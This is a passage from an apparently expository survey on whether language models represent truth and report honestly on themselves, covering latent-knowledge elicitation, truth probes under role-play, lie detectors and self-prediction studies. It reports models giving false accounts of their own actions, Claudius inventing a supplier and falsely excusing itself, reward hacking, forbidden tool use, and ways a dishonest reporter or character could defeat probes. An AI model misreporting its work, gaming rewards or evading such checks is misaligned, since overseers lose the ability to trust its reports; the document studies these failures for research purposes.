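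The proposal adds an explicit step for estimating what the character knows, much as Ahn and colleagues had a model first place each event in the past or future. Kang and colleagues are still exploring it. They have tested a simpler arrangement, in which a chat model chooses among replies written by a base model, but they measured only how closely the conversations resembled human ones. The estimates of a character's knowledge could be poor for unusual people, and an instruction to avoid a fact may fail, as it did in the forecasting experiments. The supervisor would also need a record of its earlier decisions, because judging each fact separately could produce a pupil who understands calculus but has never learned fractions.

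## Whether playing a character changes what the network represents as true

A model told to play a scholar in the year 1500 may say that the Sun circles the Earth. The network might still represent that sentence as false and write it only because the scholar would have said it. Or the role might change the representation, so that the network no longer represents the sentence as false. The model's output would be the same either way, so researchers compare it with readings of the network's internal activity.

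### A reporter that answers as a person would

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, asked how to train a model to report facts that its trainers can't check. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A network receives footage from the vault's camera and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Some plans would let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted footage would still look fine. To predict that footage, the network must have represented the swap or the tampering, but people who see only the footage would approve the plan.

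Developers could add a second output, called a reporter, that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer. Let z be what the network has worked out about the vault, and v the footage and actions that a person can see. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in training:

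- the direct translator answers T(z), where T puts what the network has worked out into human terms;
- the human simulator answers H(v), which is what a person who saw v would conclude.

The direct translator, T(z), and the human simulator, H(v), give the same answers in simple cases, so training gives no clear reason to prefer either. If people mislabel some cases, training favours the human simulator because the simulator reproduces their mistakes. The two reporters give different answers when the camera misleads people, but nobody can label those cases reliably.

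The human simulator answers from the knowledge it attributes to an observer. A chat model trained on human ratings could learn to do the same, giving the answer a rater would believe even when the network encodes a better one.

One proposed remedy was to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict or depend heavily on the network's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a dishonest reporter could still earn that reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. Similarly, a network imitating a local historian in effect picks a random year when it says when a library opened.

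### Models that make mistakes only for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. They then tested whether a probe could still find the right answers when the prompt named Bob.

The models' answers distinguished true statements from false ones much better for Alice than for Bob. In an expanded version of the study with twelve sets of questions, the best probe recovered 89 per cent of that difference, and 75 per cent on questions harder than those used to train it. A network can therefore represent the right answer while its character gives a wrong one. But these models had learned to connect one kind of mistake with one name, which is much simpler than playing a historical figure with many outdated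 beliefs.

### Truth as a kind of speaker

Nobody labels a network's training text as true or false, so it is not obvious why the network should represent truth. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that the network learns to group reliable sources together. A health agency and a broadcaster, for example, may both write formally and agree on many facts. If the network represents them as one kind of speaker, it can predict that a source reliable on one subject will be reliable on others. Joshi and colleagues call this shared representation a truthful persona. Andreas's small network, by contrast, only had to identify which type of author was writing.

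Joshi and colleagues tested the idea on Alpaca, an early chat model, with questions from TruthfulQA. In the first test, a probe used the model's activity at the end of each question to predict whether the answer would be truthful. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, peaked at about 65 per cent, which is better than chance. They conclude that, while processing the question, the model infers what kind of speaker should answer. But the probe may be responding to the question's style or to a false assumption in it, as when someone asks why a vaccine is so deadly.

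In the second test, they fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to 80 per cent of the questions and tested it on the rest. The share of truthful answers rose from 39 to 74 per cent, according to an automatic judge. Training on untruthful answers lowered it to 10 per cent, and training on ordinary trivia didn't raise it. The test questions concerned facts unrelated to the training questions, so the model must have learned something more general than the answers.

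Some of this may have been specific to TruthfulQA, where "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the share only from 54 to 59 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. Untruthful training lowered it to 31 per cent, so the evidence that a general habit carries over is stronger for falsehood than for truth.

Joshi and colleagues also trained a small network on arithmetic written by invented speakers. Each operator had a true and a false meaning. For one operator, 3 and 2 might make 5 under the true meaning and 1 under the false one. In one version of the data, some speakers nearly always used the true meanings and others rarely did. In another, each speaker was truthful about different operators, so there was no generally truthful group. When the network was trained on the first version, a probe could predict much better whether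 it would complete an equation truthfully. Only the network trained on that version consistently predicted that speakers who had been more truthful so far would be more truthful about operators it hadn't seen them use.

If real networks learn truth in this way, a truth probe may partly detect what kind of speaker would make a statement. Giving the model a role could then change the probe's reading even though the network still encodes the same facts.

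### What else a truth probe might detect

Researchers can train a probe only on statements whose truth they are sure of. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* points out that many other properties coincide with truth in such statements, such as being commonly believed or being believed by one particular person. In its experiments on LLaMA 30B, five out of six probes trained on plain statements did worse than chance on negated statements. Adding some negated statements to the training data didn't solve the problem.

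They also tested contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no labels. It trains a probe p on pairs consisting of a statement s and its negation, and minimises

loss = (p(s) + p(not s) − 1)² + min(p(s), p(not s))²

The first term is small when the two scores add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to zero. Scores that track the truth meet both conditions, but so would scores that track the beliefs of any certain and consistent speaker, including the plague physician. In LLaMA 30B, these probes had a low loss but were right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time.

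When a probe is more accurate than a model's answers, this may not mean that the model represented the right answer but gave a different one. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes with answers in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two older base models. On one set of claims, GPT-J's answers were right 50 per cent of the time and the probe's 71 per cent. On the other two sets, the probe and the model were rarely both confident when they disagreed. The probe had also been trained on many labelled examples, and the model on none. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on examples, its answers became more accurate than the probe's on two of the three sets.

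Even in principle, no truth probe can be right about every sentence in a language that can describe the probe. Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, gives the example of a sentence stating that the probe will score it as false. The sentence is true if the probe scores it as false and false if the probe scores it as true, so the probe is wrong either way. This matters little for ordinary facts, and a simple probe that Jansma trained correctly classified 94 per cent of 36 new sentences.

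### Darwin and the aether

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether playing a role changes a truth probe's readings. They used ten historical figures, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. Each character had several kinds of statements, with 120 of each kind. The four main kinds differ in whether the statement is true today and whether the character would have accepted it, as these examples for Darwin show.

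| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | An aether transmits light. | The Sun orbits the Earth. |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection. | The continents drift. |

The main comparison is between false statements the character would believe, such as that the aether exists, and false statements the character would reject, such as that the Sun orbits the Earth. If playing a role changes only what the model says, the probe should score both kinds alike. If the network represents the character's beliefs as true, the score should rise only for the first kind.

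Sturgeon and colleagues used four methods to produce the characters in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B:

- a prompt that described the character's period, style and limits of knowledge;
- up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, without the name;
- fine-tuning on 300 answers in character;
- character training, in which the model learns to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character, then learns from the character's reflections on itself.

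For comparison, they also studied emergent misalignment, in which narrow training, such as on insecure code, makes a model broadly malicious. They mainly trained models on bad medical advice, then tested them on other falsehoods, including denials of historical atrocities.

They trained the probe on 800 true and 800 false statements and put its readings on a common scale:

calibrated score = (raw score − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements)

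On the probe's calibrated scale, a typical falsehood scores 0 and a typical truth scores 1. With a prompt alone, Llama claimed to be the character in every identity test, but the probe's scores changed little. In Qwen, the prompt raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by only 0.03 more than those of matched falsehoods. In Llama, the difference was 0.86 in what appear to be the probe's raw units, and it was positive for all 15 characters. Character training gave a difference of 0.56 in those units, or about 0.04 on the calibrated scale, so the prompt's effect was probably about 0.06 on the calibrated scale. Fine-tuning raised the scores of the characters' false beliefs by 0.05 in Llama and 0.04 in Qwen.

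### How firmly a character holds a false belief

Sturgeon and colleagues also tested how the models treated these claims in conversation. They made the model assert a false belief, then had the user reply that many experts disagree. In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama. The probe results are how much more the scores rose for the relevant falsehoods than for control falsehoods, using a new probe trained on each altered model.

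| Training | Extra rise in probe score | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning in character | −0.03 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.20 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.27 | 56% | 82% |

Sturgeon and colleagues report that when a user challenged the fine-tuned Darwin about the aether, he replied that he was no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. This might simply be good acting, since the researchers had described Darwin as modest. But of the statements the fine-tuned characters would have accepted, they defended 65 per cent of the true ones and only 14 per cent of the false ones. Darwin couldn't have known which of his beliefs later science would overturn, so the difference probably comes from the network's modern knowledge, which affects how firmly the character speaks even when he doesn't state it.

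Character training had a larger effect, but its measured size depends heavily on the probe. A probe trained on the altered model gave 0.20. The original model's probe gave 0.04, and 0.39 after the researchers recalibrated its scale. All three figures are positive, so the network seems to represent the character's false beliefs as somewhat closer to true, but it is hard to tell by how much.

Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning selects a character the model already contains, as the persona selection model would predict, while emergent misalignment partly changes the model's own view of the world. Part of their evidence is that emergent misalignment turned the truth direction in Llama. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions was 0.58, where 1 means they are the same and 0 means they are perpendicular. However, character training turned the direction further,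 to a similarity of 0.40, so this effect isn't specific to emergent misalignment.

A comparison with equal amounts of training is better evidence. After 7,049 examples in the voice of Ada Lovelace, the scores for Lovelace's false beliefs rose by 0.17 in Llama, and the model defended 3 per cent of them. After the same number of examples of bad medical advice, the scores for historical falsehoods rose by 0.44, and the model defended 46 per cent of its false claims. For Lovelace, this comparison used ordinary fine-tuning rather than the full character training.

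For emergent misalignment, the probe results didn't always match the model's behavior in conversation. In Llama, probe scores rose by 0.29 for denials of atrocities but by only 0.01 for everyday falsehoods such as a wrong capital city, while in conversation the model defended false claims of every kind at high rates. The training seems to have made the model more likely to defend its claims in general, as well as changing what it represents as true.

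In Llama, character training also lowered the probe scores of modern truths that the character would have rejected, and the model denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than before. Knowledge withheld this way could be harder to recover than knowledge hidden by a prompt. Prompts and ordinary fine-tuning did not significantly lower these scores. The result for prompts is weak evidence, though, because Sturgeon and colleagues checked it at a layer of Llama where their probe could no longer distinguish true from false statements in a chat.

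### A scholar in the year 1500

A second study, Ghosh's *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (2026), reports that truth probes do follow the character. Ghosh told Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. In that role, the models said that 41 to 89 per cent of the falsehoods people believed then were true, compared with 3 to 6 per cent without the role. The probes' readings also shifted towards "true".

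To find out whether this shift caused the answers, Ghosh removed the truth directions from the models' activity. The usual way to remove a direction d of length 1 from activity x is

new activity = x − (x · d)d

Removing the direction d subtracts only the part of the activity that lies along it. If the models had called the falsehoods true because they represented them as true along d, this removal should have cancelled most of the role's effect. It reduced the effect by only 0 to 13 per cent.

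Ghosh also tried a probe at the point where the model was about to answer. Its readings correlated strongly with the answers (0.82 to 0.94), but it accounted for only 1 to 18 per cent of the effect. The results were similar when the models wrote full sentences and when fine-tuning produced the character. Ghosh is fairly confident that the effect exists in these four model families but less certain about the mechanism. Ghosh tested only linear probes, which read a single direction or a weighted sum of the network's activity.

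### How far the two studies disagree

Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that a prompt causes little change in what the network represents as true, while Ghosh finds that the probes follow the persona. Much of this disagreement may come from measuring different things. Ghosh's figures of 41 to 89 per cent are percentages of the models' answers, so they don't show how far the probes moved. Sturgeon and colleagues measured that distance. In Llama, their probe also shifted towards each character's beliefs, but only by a small part of the distance between a typical falsehood and a typical truth.

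If a probe sorts statements into true and false, a small shift in their average score can still change how it classifies many of them. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5 and a hundred old beliefs score 0.48. Raising each score by 0.05 would move all of them to the "true" side.

The tasks also differed. Sturgeon and colleagues read the network's activity at the end of a statement in the user's turn, before the character had to respond. Ghosh's models had to judge whether each statement was true, so their activity might already have contained the answer they were about to give. That would be most likely just before the answer, where the probe closely matched the answers. Researchers would need to use both measures on the same models, prompts and statements to find out how far a prompt moves the truth direction.

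The two studies agree more closely on how a character comes to say something false. Sturgeon and colleagues found that a prompt could change the speaker completely while changing the truth reading little. Ghosh found that the reading did change, but removing it made little difference to the answers. A model can therefore state a character's false belief without first representing it as true, at least along the directions these probes measure.

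The network must then rely on some other signal to produce the character's answers. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a second probe to distinguish the false beliefs of a character's period from falsehoods the character would have rejected. It was right 95 per cent of the time, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction. The second probe's direction may help produce the character's answers, but neither study tested that. Removing the truth direction may also have had little effect because the network holds the same information elsewhere, as may happen with the features for known and unknown names.

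### Belief, plausibility and lie detection

Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may track how likely or coherent a statement is instead of whether the model believes it. Statements about the aether are false, but they sound more plausible than most falsehoods one would use to train a probe, and they fit well into a conversation with a Victorian naturalist. If the probe tracks plausibility, its score could therefore rise slightly when the model plays Darwin, even if nothing like a belief has changed.

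The rise was small, which is some evidence against the simplest form of this objection. A prompt about Darwin makes the model much more likely to produce a statement in favour of the aether, so the output of a probe that tracked only what the current speaker would say should have risen much more. The objection is harder to rule out for Ghosh's larger claim that the probes follow the persona, because a general measure of how well a statement fits the scene would also follow the persona.

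Plausibility could also explain why the fine-tuned characters more often defended the false beliefs that the probe scored higher. They defended about 27 per cent of those one standard deviation above the average score and 7 per cent of those one standard deviation below it. Sturgeon and colleagues repeated the analysis using how much training had changed each score. If the statements' initial plausibility explains the pattern, this change should matter less. The correlation fell from 0.21 to 0.15. Comparing statements to which the network assigns equal probability in ordinary text would test this more directly.

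The distinction matters for lie detection, which requires knowing that a model believes the opposite of what it says. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that many models trained for such tests didn't meet this requirement, which makes earlier results hard to interpret. They built 13 reasoning models with hidden beliefs, verified those beliefs from the models' written reasoning, and tried four lie detectors on them. They also tested the detectors on 31 open-weight models, using prompts that led them to lie.

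All four detectors worked better on the prompted lies when the models were more capable. The two probes and a detector based on token probabilities did much worse on the 13 trained models. Training may have changed how these networks represent truth, as character training did in Llama, but the drop in accuracy doesn't establish the cause. The fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, still reached 82 per cent balanced accuracy, a measure that gives equal weight to lies and honest answers. It did this well partly because Cooney and colleagues had kept only models whose hidden beliefs could be read in their reasoning.

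## What models say about their own abilities and behaviour

Chat models make false statements about themselves as well as about the world. They may describe actions they can't have taken, methods they didn't use or habits they don't have. People usually know what they did a moment ago, so readers expect a human-like character to know what it just did. The network may encode much less about itself than such a character would know, so the model's claims about itself can be confident guesses, like an invented birthday.

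### A laptop, a blazer and a carried digit

In 2025, Chowdhury and colleagues at the research lab Transluce found that o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. Marks and colleagues, who cite the case, report that o3 also described mistakes in using this laptop, such as miscopying a number that had wrapped onto a second line of the screen. A network that continues a programmer's side of a conversation could supply these details without aiming to deceive anyone, even though they might serve as an excuse for a wrong number. A programmer could have said the same thing truthfully after the same task.

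Models often imply in passing that they are human. When a user asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Marks and colleagues attribute this to the many human personas in the training text, which sometimes lead the network to portray the Assistant as a person with a body.

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop at Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month under the name Claudius. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* reports that on 31 March, Claudius referred to a deal with a Sarah from Andon Labs, who didn't exist. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to change suppliers, and later claimed to have signed contracts in person at the Simpsons' home address. The next day it told customers that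 it would deliver their orders itself, "wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie".

According to Engadget's *Anthropic's Claude stocked a fridge with metal cubes*, when people told Claudius that it had no body, it repeatedly contacted building security to say where the guards would find it and what it was wearing. It backed down only after noticing that the date was April Fool's Day, and then falsely claimed that someone had told it to pretend as a joke. Each new statement fitted the earlier ones better than it fitted the facts. Similarly, a model that has guessed 1911 for the library may go on to mention the coronation. Anthropic warned against drawing broad conclusions from the Claudius case alone.

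Models also do poorly on simple questions about what they are. *AwarenessBench*, by Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), includes questions such as whether the model could more easily persuade someone by replying thoughtfully or by relying on its charm, wit and beauty. On these questions, 18 models averaged only about 62 per cent above the score for random guessing. That average covers models from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5, so newer ones may do better.

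Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59 to get 95, but when asked how, it gave a false account that no user could have recognised as false. It said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as schools teach. Lindsey and colleagues traced the calculation with the method they used on the Michael Batkin question, and found two processes running in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gave 95.

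The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that contained no explicit sum. For example, the network used it to complete a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, because 1959 plus 36 gives the publication year, 1995. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through adjustments to its weights that made correct answers more likely. Neither process requires the explanation to match the calculation. Claude's reply would have been a good answer from a person, but the network had no evident access to the method it had used.

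### Comparing predictions with behaviour

These odd claims don't show how reliable models' ordinary self-reports are. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this reliability in *Strangers to Themselves* by measuring how models behave and asking them to predict it.

They used nine evaluations. Four consist of short questions:

- capability, or how often a model answers exam questions correctly;
- sycophancy, or how often it abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees;
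- reward hacking, or how often it picks an answer it believes is wrong because that answer earns more points;
- discrimination, or how much its yes-or-no decisions on matters such as loans and parole depend on a person's age, sex and race.

The other five measure lying under pressure, using a forbidden tool, breaking an airline's rules, handing customers over to a human, and harmful acts such as blackmail in an invented company. The test covered twelve model entries. Six were small or medium-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without a reasoning mode.

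Each evaluation has several conditions. In the sycophancy test, a condition is an exam subject, so a model might give way often in philosophy and rarely in arithmetic. For each condition i, Blandfort and Pawar compared the measured rate yᵢ with the model's prediction ŷᵢ. Their main score is the correlation r between the two sets of numbers, which is 1 for a perfect match in pattern and 0 for no relation. They also calculated

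bias = average of (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)

Correlation and bias measure different things. A model that predicts every rate exactly 20 percentage points too low has a correlation of 1 and a bias of −0.20. If a model gives the same prediction for every condition, its predictions have no useful pattern, and the researchers scored its correlation as zero.

When a model predicted its own behaviour from a short description of the situation, its predictions had an average correlation of +0.04 with what it did, almost no better than chance. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, predicted that it would never give way to a user in any subject. The correlation rose to +0.19 when the model also saw its own measured rates in other conditions, and reached +0.24 when it saw the exact questions used to test it.

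The extra information was no more useful to the model it described than to other models. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, scored +0.28 when predicting a model's behaviour from the same records. In a further comparison on development data, each small model read its own records and those of the others, and their predictions averaged +0.24 for themselves and +0.25 for the others.

### Replacing "you" with "AI agents in general"

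A correlation of +0.24 could still reflect some self-knowledge, or a model could get it just by knowing how chat models usually behave. If most chat models give way more often in philosophy than in arithmetic, a model that says this about itself will usually be right.

Blandfort and Pawar therefore asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general". This generic question gives the model the same information but doesn't ask about its own habits. A model that knew how it differed from other assistants should predict its own behaviour better when asked about itself. When the model could see the exact questions, its generic answers predicted its behaviour at +0.28, slightly better than its answers about itself did.

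The table gives the correlations for all nine evaluations together and for three of them separately.

| What predicts the model's behaviour | All nine | Discrimination | Sycophancy | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its answer about itself, from a description | +0.04 | −0.11 | +0.03 | +0.06 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, from a description | +0.16 | +0.15 | +0.19 | +0.10 |
| Its answer about itself, with the exact questions | +0.24 | +0.26 | +0.37 | +0.43 |
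| Its answer about AI agents in general, with the exact questions | +0.28 | +0.26 | +0.43 | +0.40 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged, with the exact questions | +0.35 | +0.29 | +0.43 | +0.62 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | +0.53 | +0.31 | +0.67 | +0.83 |

One objection is that a model might answer the generic question by working out what it would do itself. Equal scores would then be compatible with good self-knowledge, since both answers would draw on it. Blandfort and Pawar tried to rule this out by rewriting the instructions in the third person, so that the word "you" didn't appear before the question. The two kinds of answer still did equally well, but the model had to read the test question and could have worked out its own reply.

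A better test compared each model's answers about itself with the behaviour of every model in the study. If the answers drew on self-knowledge, they should match the behaviour of the model that gave them more closely than that of other models. They matched the model's own behaviour at +0.27 and other models' behaviour at +0.25. Together with the results from the generic question, this is strong evidence that most of what models say about their own behaviour describes AI assistants in general.

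The averages of other models' answers do better still, but that comparison is less fair because averaging cancels some random errors. A group can therefore beat a single model even if each member has less information about that model than the model has about itself.

A small part of the signal may be specific to the model. After Blandfort and Pawar removed what other models' behaviour could predict, answers based on the exact questions still correlated at +0.12 with the model's own behaviour, mainly because of the discrimination and sycophancy tests. This doesn't establish self-knowledge, because a model might have read the questions more carefully than the other models' average behaviour accounts for.

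The larger models were not clearly better at predicting themselves. On the four tests with short questions, self-reports from the three frontier models scored only 0.02 higher than those from the smaller ones, though the margin of error was wide enough that a modest improvement is possible. Reasoning helped two of the three predict themselves from the exact questions, but it also improved their answers about AI agents in general.

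### How much there was to know

A model can't show that it knows itself on a test where all models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation in each test was specific to a model:

model-specific share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²

Here r_pool is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the other models, and c is the highest correlation possible given random measurement error. If r_pool reaches c, there is nothing left for self-knowledge to explain.

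On the capability test, the share was only about 0.04. Models largely agree on which exam subjects are hard, so one can predict where a model will do badly without knowing anything about it. The near tie on this test between a model's answers about itself and its generic answers is therefore weak evidence about self-knowledge.

The share reached about 0.97 on evaluations of rule-breaking by agents, where the models differed much more. Those tests have another limitation, which is that the model saw only the start of a long interaction, so a poor prediction could mean that the conversation was hard to foresee. Each correlation was also based on as few as seven tasks.

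The discrimination test largely avoids both problems. About three-quarters of its reliable variation was specific to a model, and the prompt contained everything the model would see when making the decision. Answers about "you" and answers about AI agents in general both scored +0.26. This match is better evidence against self-knowledge than the similar result on exam questions.

### Forecasting success before trying a task

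In the capability test, the model saw each of 20 full questions in a subject and gave the probability that it would answer correctly. Blandfort and Pawar averaged these forecasts for each subject and compared the averages with the model's scores across 23 subjects. The correlation was +0.43, much higher than the +0.06 for forecasts made from a description of the subject. The forecasts were about 7 percentage points too high on average.

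A user who wants to know whether a model can do a task would learn more by showing it the task than by asking about the subject. Similar models' scores would be a much better guide, because the average score of other models had a correlation of +0.83.

Predicting whether its answer will be right is also harder for a model than predicting the answer itself, because it may require knowledge the model lacks. A model that has learned a common misconception could predict its answer perfectly and still wrongly predict that it will be marked correct.

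Further results suggest that reading a question gives a model some information about its own chances of success. In early tests on the development data, Blandfort and Pawar asked each of the six smaller models to forecast the success of another, named model. The forecasts matched the named model's results at +0.21 and the forecasting model's own results at +0.28. The researchers suggest that a model partly works through each question as it reads, and that this affects all its forecasts. If so, the generic question may hide a little of a model's ability to predict its own results.

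In the final test, a model's forecasts correlated only slightly better with its own scores (+0.43) than with other models' scores (+0.40). This advantage disappeared when the researchers gave only a description and used model names. All five other models predicted Llama 3.3 70B's strong and weak subjects better than Llama did.

In *AwarenessBench*, Li and colleagues ask for a judgement after the attempt. The model answers a very hard question, then says "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it knows how to solve it. Its score is

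(right answers judged "Yes" + wrong answers judged "No") / all questions

A weak model can score well on this measure. If a model answers only 20 per cent of the questions correctly and always says "No", it scores 80 per cent without distinguishing the questions it can answer from those it can't. Li and colleagues also test whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The best model they tested scored higher overall than any of three groups of people, but most models did markedly worse than people on the parts covering self-awareness and judging one's own thinking.

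Maths experiments by Li, Du and colleagues showed that a model's internal confidence before an attempt can be just as poor a guide to its success as its stated forecast.

### Answers that flatter the speaker

Models predicted different rates for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six of nine evaluations that measure something harmful, Blandfort and Pawar found that models' predictions for themselves were 15 percentage points lower when they were given a description of the evaluation, and 9 points lower when they saw the exact questions. On the capability test, where a high rate reflects well on the model, predictions for themselves were 7 points higher with a description and 2 points higher with the questions.

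The clearest case involved a forbidden tool. Given a description, every model predicted that it would never use the tool, but the models whose behaviour varied enough to score used it about 42 per cent of the time on average.

The more flattering answer is sometimes the more accurate one. When models predicted reward hacking from a description, their estimates were 2 points too low for themselves and 31 points too high for AI agents in general. The models seem to lower their estimates for themselves whether or not their estimates for agents in general are right.

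The wording of the question may explain part of this. Models may answer "Would you do this?" with a statement of principle, but estimate how often other agents do it when asked about them. When only the subject of the question was changed, the six smaller models gave an answer of exactly zero 72 per cent of the time for "you" and 49 per cent of the time for a typical assistant. Describing the bad behaviour more plainly made the denials stronger. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction for reward hacking fell from 75 per cent to zero once the prompt explained that reward hacking meant choosing a wrong answer for points.

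A well-behaved assistant character would be expected to answer this way, so the Assistant may be describing what such a character would do rather than what the network does. Deliberate concealment could produce the same answers. Blandfort and Pawar tried methods that survey researchers use to make embarrassing admissions easier, such as asking only how many items on a list apply. These methods brought no general improvement, which is evidence against the idea that most models know their own rates and hide them. However, Blandfort and Pawar say they can't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

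### Evidence for privileged access

Other experiments suggest that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own replies to a given prompt. These models predicted their own replies better than other models that had been trained on examples of the first models' behaviour, and Binder and colleagues took this as evidence of privileged access. If both models learned from the same examples, the advantage should come from something the examples don't contain.

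Blandfort and Pawar question whether the comparison is strict enough. The outside model learns from a limited number of examples, so it may do worse because it has seen too few. They consider the measured behaviour of many other models a harder baseline to beat. They also point out that Binder and colleagues asked models to predict a single event, the second word of a reply to one prompt, rather than a pattern over many conversations, like how often they give way to users.

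Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models have some ability to detect and describe their own internal activity, and that more capable models generally do this better. Blandfort and Pawar found no such improvement in models' predictions of their own behaviour. Both results can be right, because information about a network's activity during one reply needn't include how the model would act in other situations.

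Models can also have access to some of their internal processes but not others. The features for familiar names affect whether Claude 3.5 Haiku says it knows an athlete, so what it says about its knowledge depends partly on a real internal signal. But the same model gave a false account of how it had added two numbers. A reliable report about one internal process is therefore no reason to trust a report about another.

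Researchers disagree about whether models recognise their own writing. Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that some models can do this better than chance, but a 2025 study by Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues found that the ten models it tested rarely could. The network may contain information that would help, since G. and Lindsey found that post-trained models are much less uncertain about text they wrote themselves, but recognition would still depend on whether that information affects the model's answer.

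### Training a model on its own record

If ordinary training doesn't teach a model about itself, developers could try to teach it directly. Blandfort and Pawar trained each of four models on measurements of its own behaviour. Each training example showed several yes-or-no questions of one kind, asked how many out of 100 such questions the model would answer "Yes", and gave the measured number as the target.

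A test of the result used a tendency that differs greatly between models. Some models admit to a behaviour more often when the question is worded so that admitting to it means saying "yes" rather than "no", and the size of this gap varies by topic. After training, the correlation between Gemma 4 31B's predictions of its own gap on new topics and the actual gap rose from 0.76 to about 0.95. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, it rose from −0.17 to about 0.72.

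However, the training also changed the behaviour that the models were learning to predict. Let M₀ be the original model and M₁ the one that results from training:

M₁ = M₀ trained on the behaviour of M₀

M₁ learns a description of M₀, which is accurate for M₁ only if training has left the model's behaviour much the same. Gemma's gaps moved by only 0.05 on average, but Llama 3.3 70B's moved by 0.27, so the trained Llama was partly describing the model as it was before training. Measuring M₁ and training again would produce M₂, whose behaviour might differ again.

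The gains didn't carry over well to other kinds of behaviour. In Gemma, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour rose from zero to +0.41 on the discrimination test. About 0.12 of that rise came from the model's behaviour becoming more like that of other models, which made it easier for anyone to predict. The correlation fell from −0.11 to −0.34 for sycophancy and hardly changed for capability. Training could therefore teach a model some facts about itself without giving it a general ability to describe its behaviour.

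Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the training that Binder and colleagues used, with 30,000 examples in which a model predicts something about its next reply. The table shows how often two of the models correctly predicted this for prompts from new categories, and how well their self-reports predicted their behaviour across evaluations.

| Model | Predicting one reply, before | Predicting one reply, after | Self-reports, before | Self-reports, after |
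|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% | 73.6% | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% | 70.2% | +0.13 | +0.20 |

Always giving the most common answer would be right about 43 per cent of the time, so both models learned a good deal about their next reply, but they learned little or nothing about their habits. Blandfort and Pawar suggest a reason, which they label as interpretation. While the network reads a prompt, it may already represent much of its reply, so training only has to connect that information to the answer. But nothing in a single prompt requires the network to represent how often it would give way to users across hundreds of conversations. It may have to memorise such rates as separate facts, which would explain why learning them doesn't help with new kinds of behaviour. Reports on a particular act could be easier to train, as in OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language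 models honest* (2025), where a model learns to report that it has broken an instruction or taken a shortcut.

Researchers could test the explanation by recording a model's internal activity as it answers and training a probe to predict how often the model behaves in particular ways overall. If the probe made accurate predictions for kinds of behaviour it wasn't trained on, that would indicate that the network encodes information about its habits that its self-reports leave out. If several kinds of probe failed, the model might have no such information to report.

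## Training models to report what they really know and do

A model may learn to act on what its network encodes about a single question, even though it can't report habits that the network doesn't encode. Developers can check a model's answers, then train it to abstain or state low confidence where it tends to be wrong. This training can reduce errors by connecting the network's own signals, such as those for unfamiliar names, to what the Assistant says, or by making the Assistant a more cautious character who hedges whenever a question sounds hard. Developers can tell these apart by testing the model on questions that sound hard but whose answers the network encodes, and on questions that sound easy but whose answers it doesn't encode.

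### Labelling a model's own failures

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, built training examples around the model's own mistakes:

1. Ask the model every question in a training set once, and compare its answers with the right ones.
2. Write the right answer after each question, followed by "I am sure" if the model had got it right and "I am unsure" if it hadn't.
3. Fine-tune the model on these examples.

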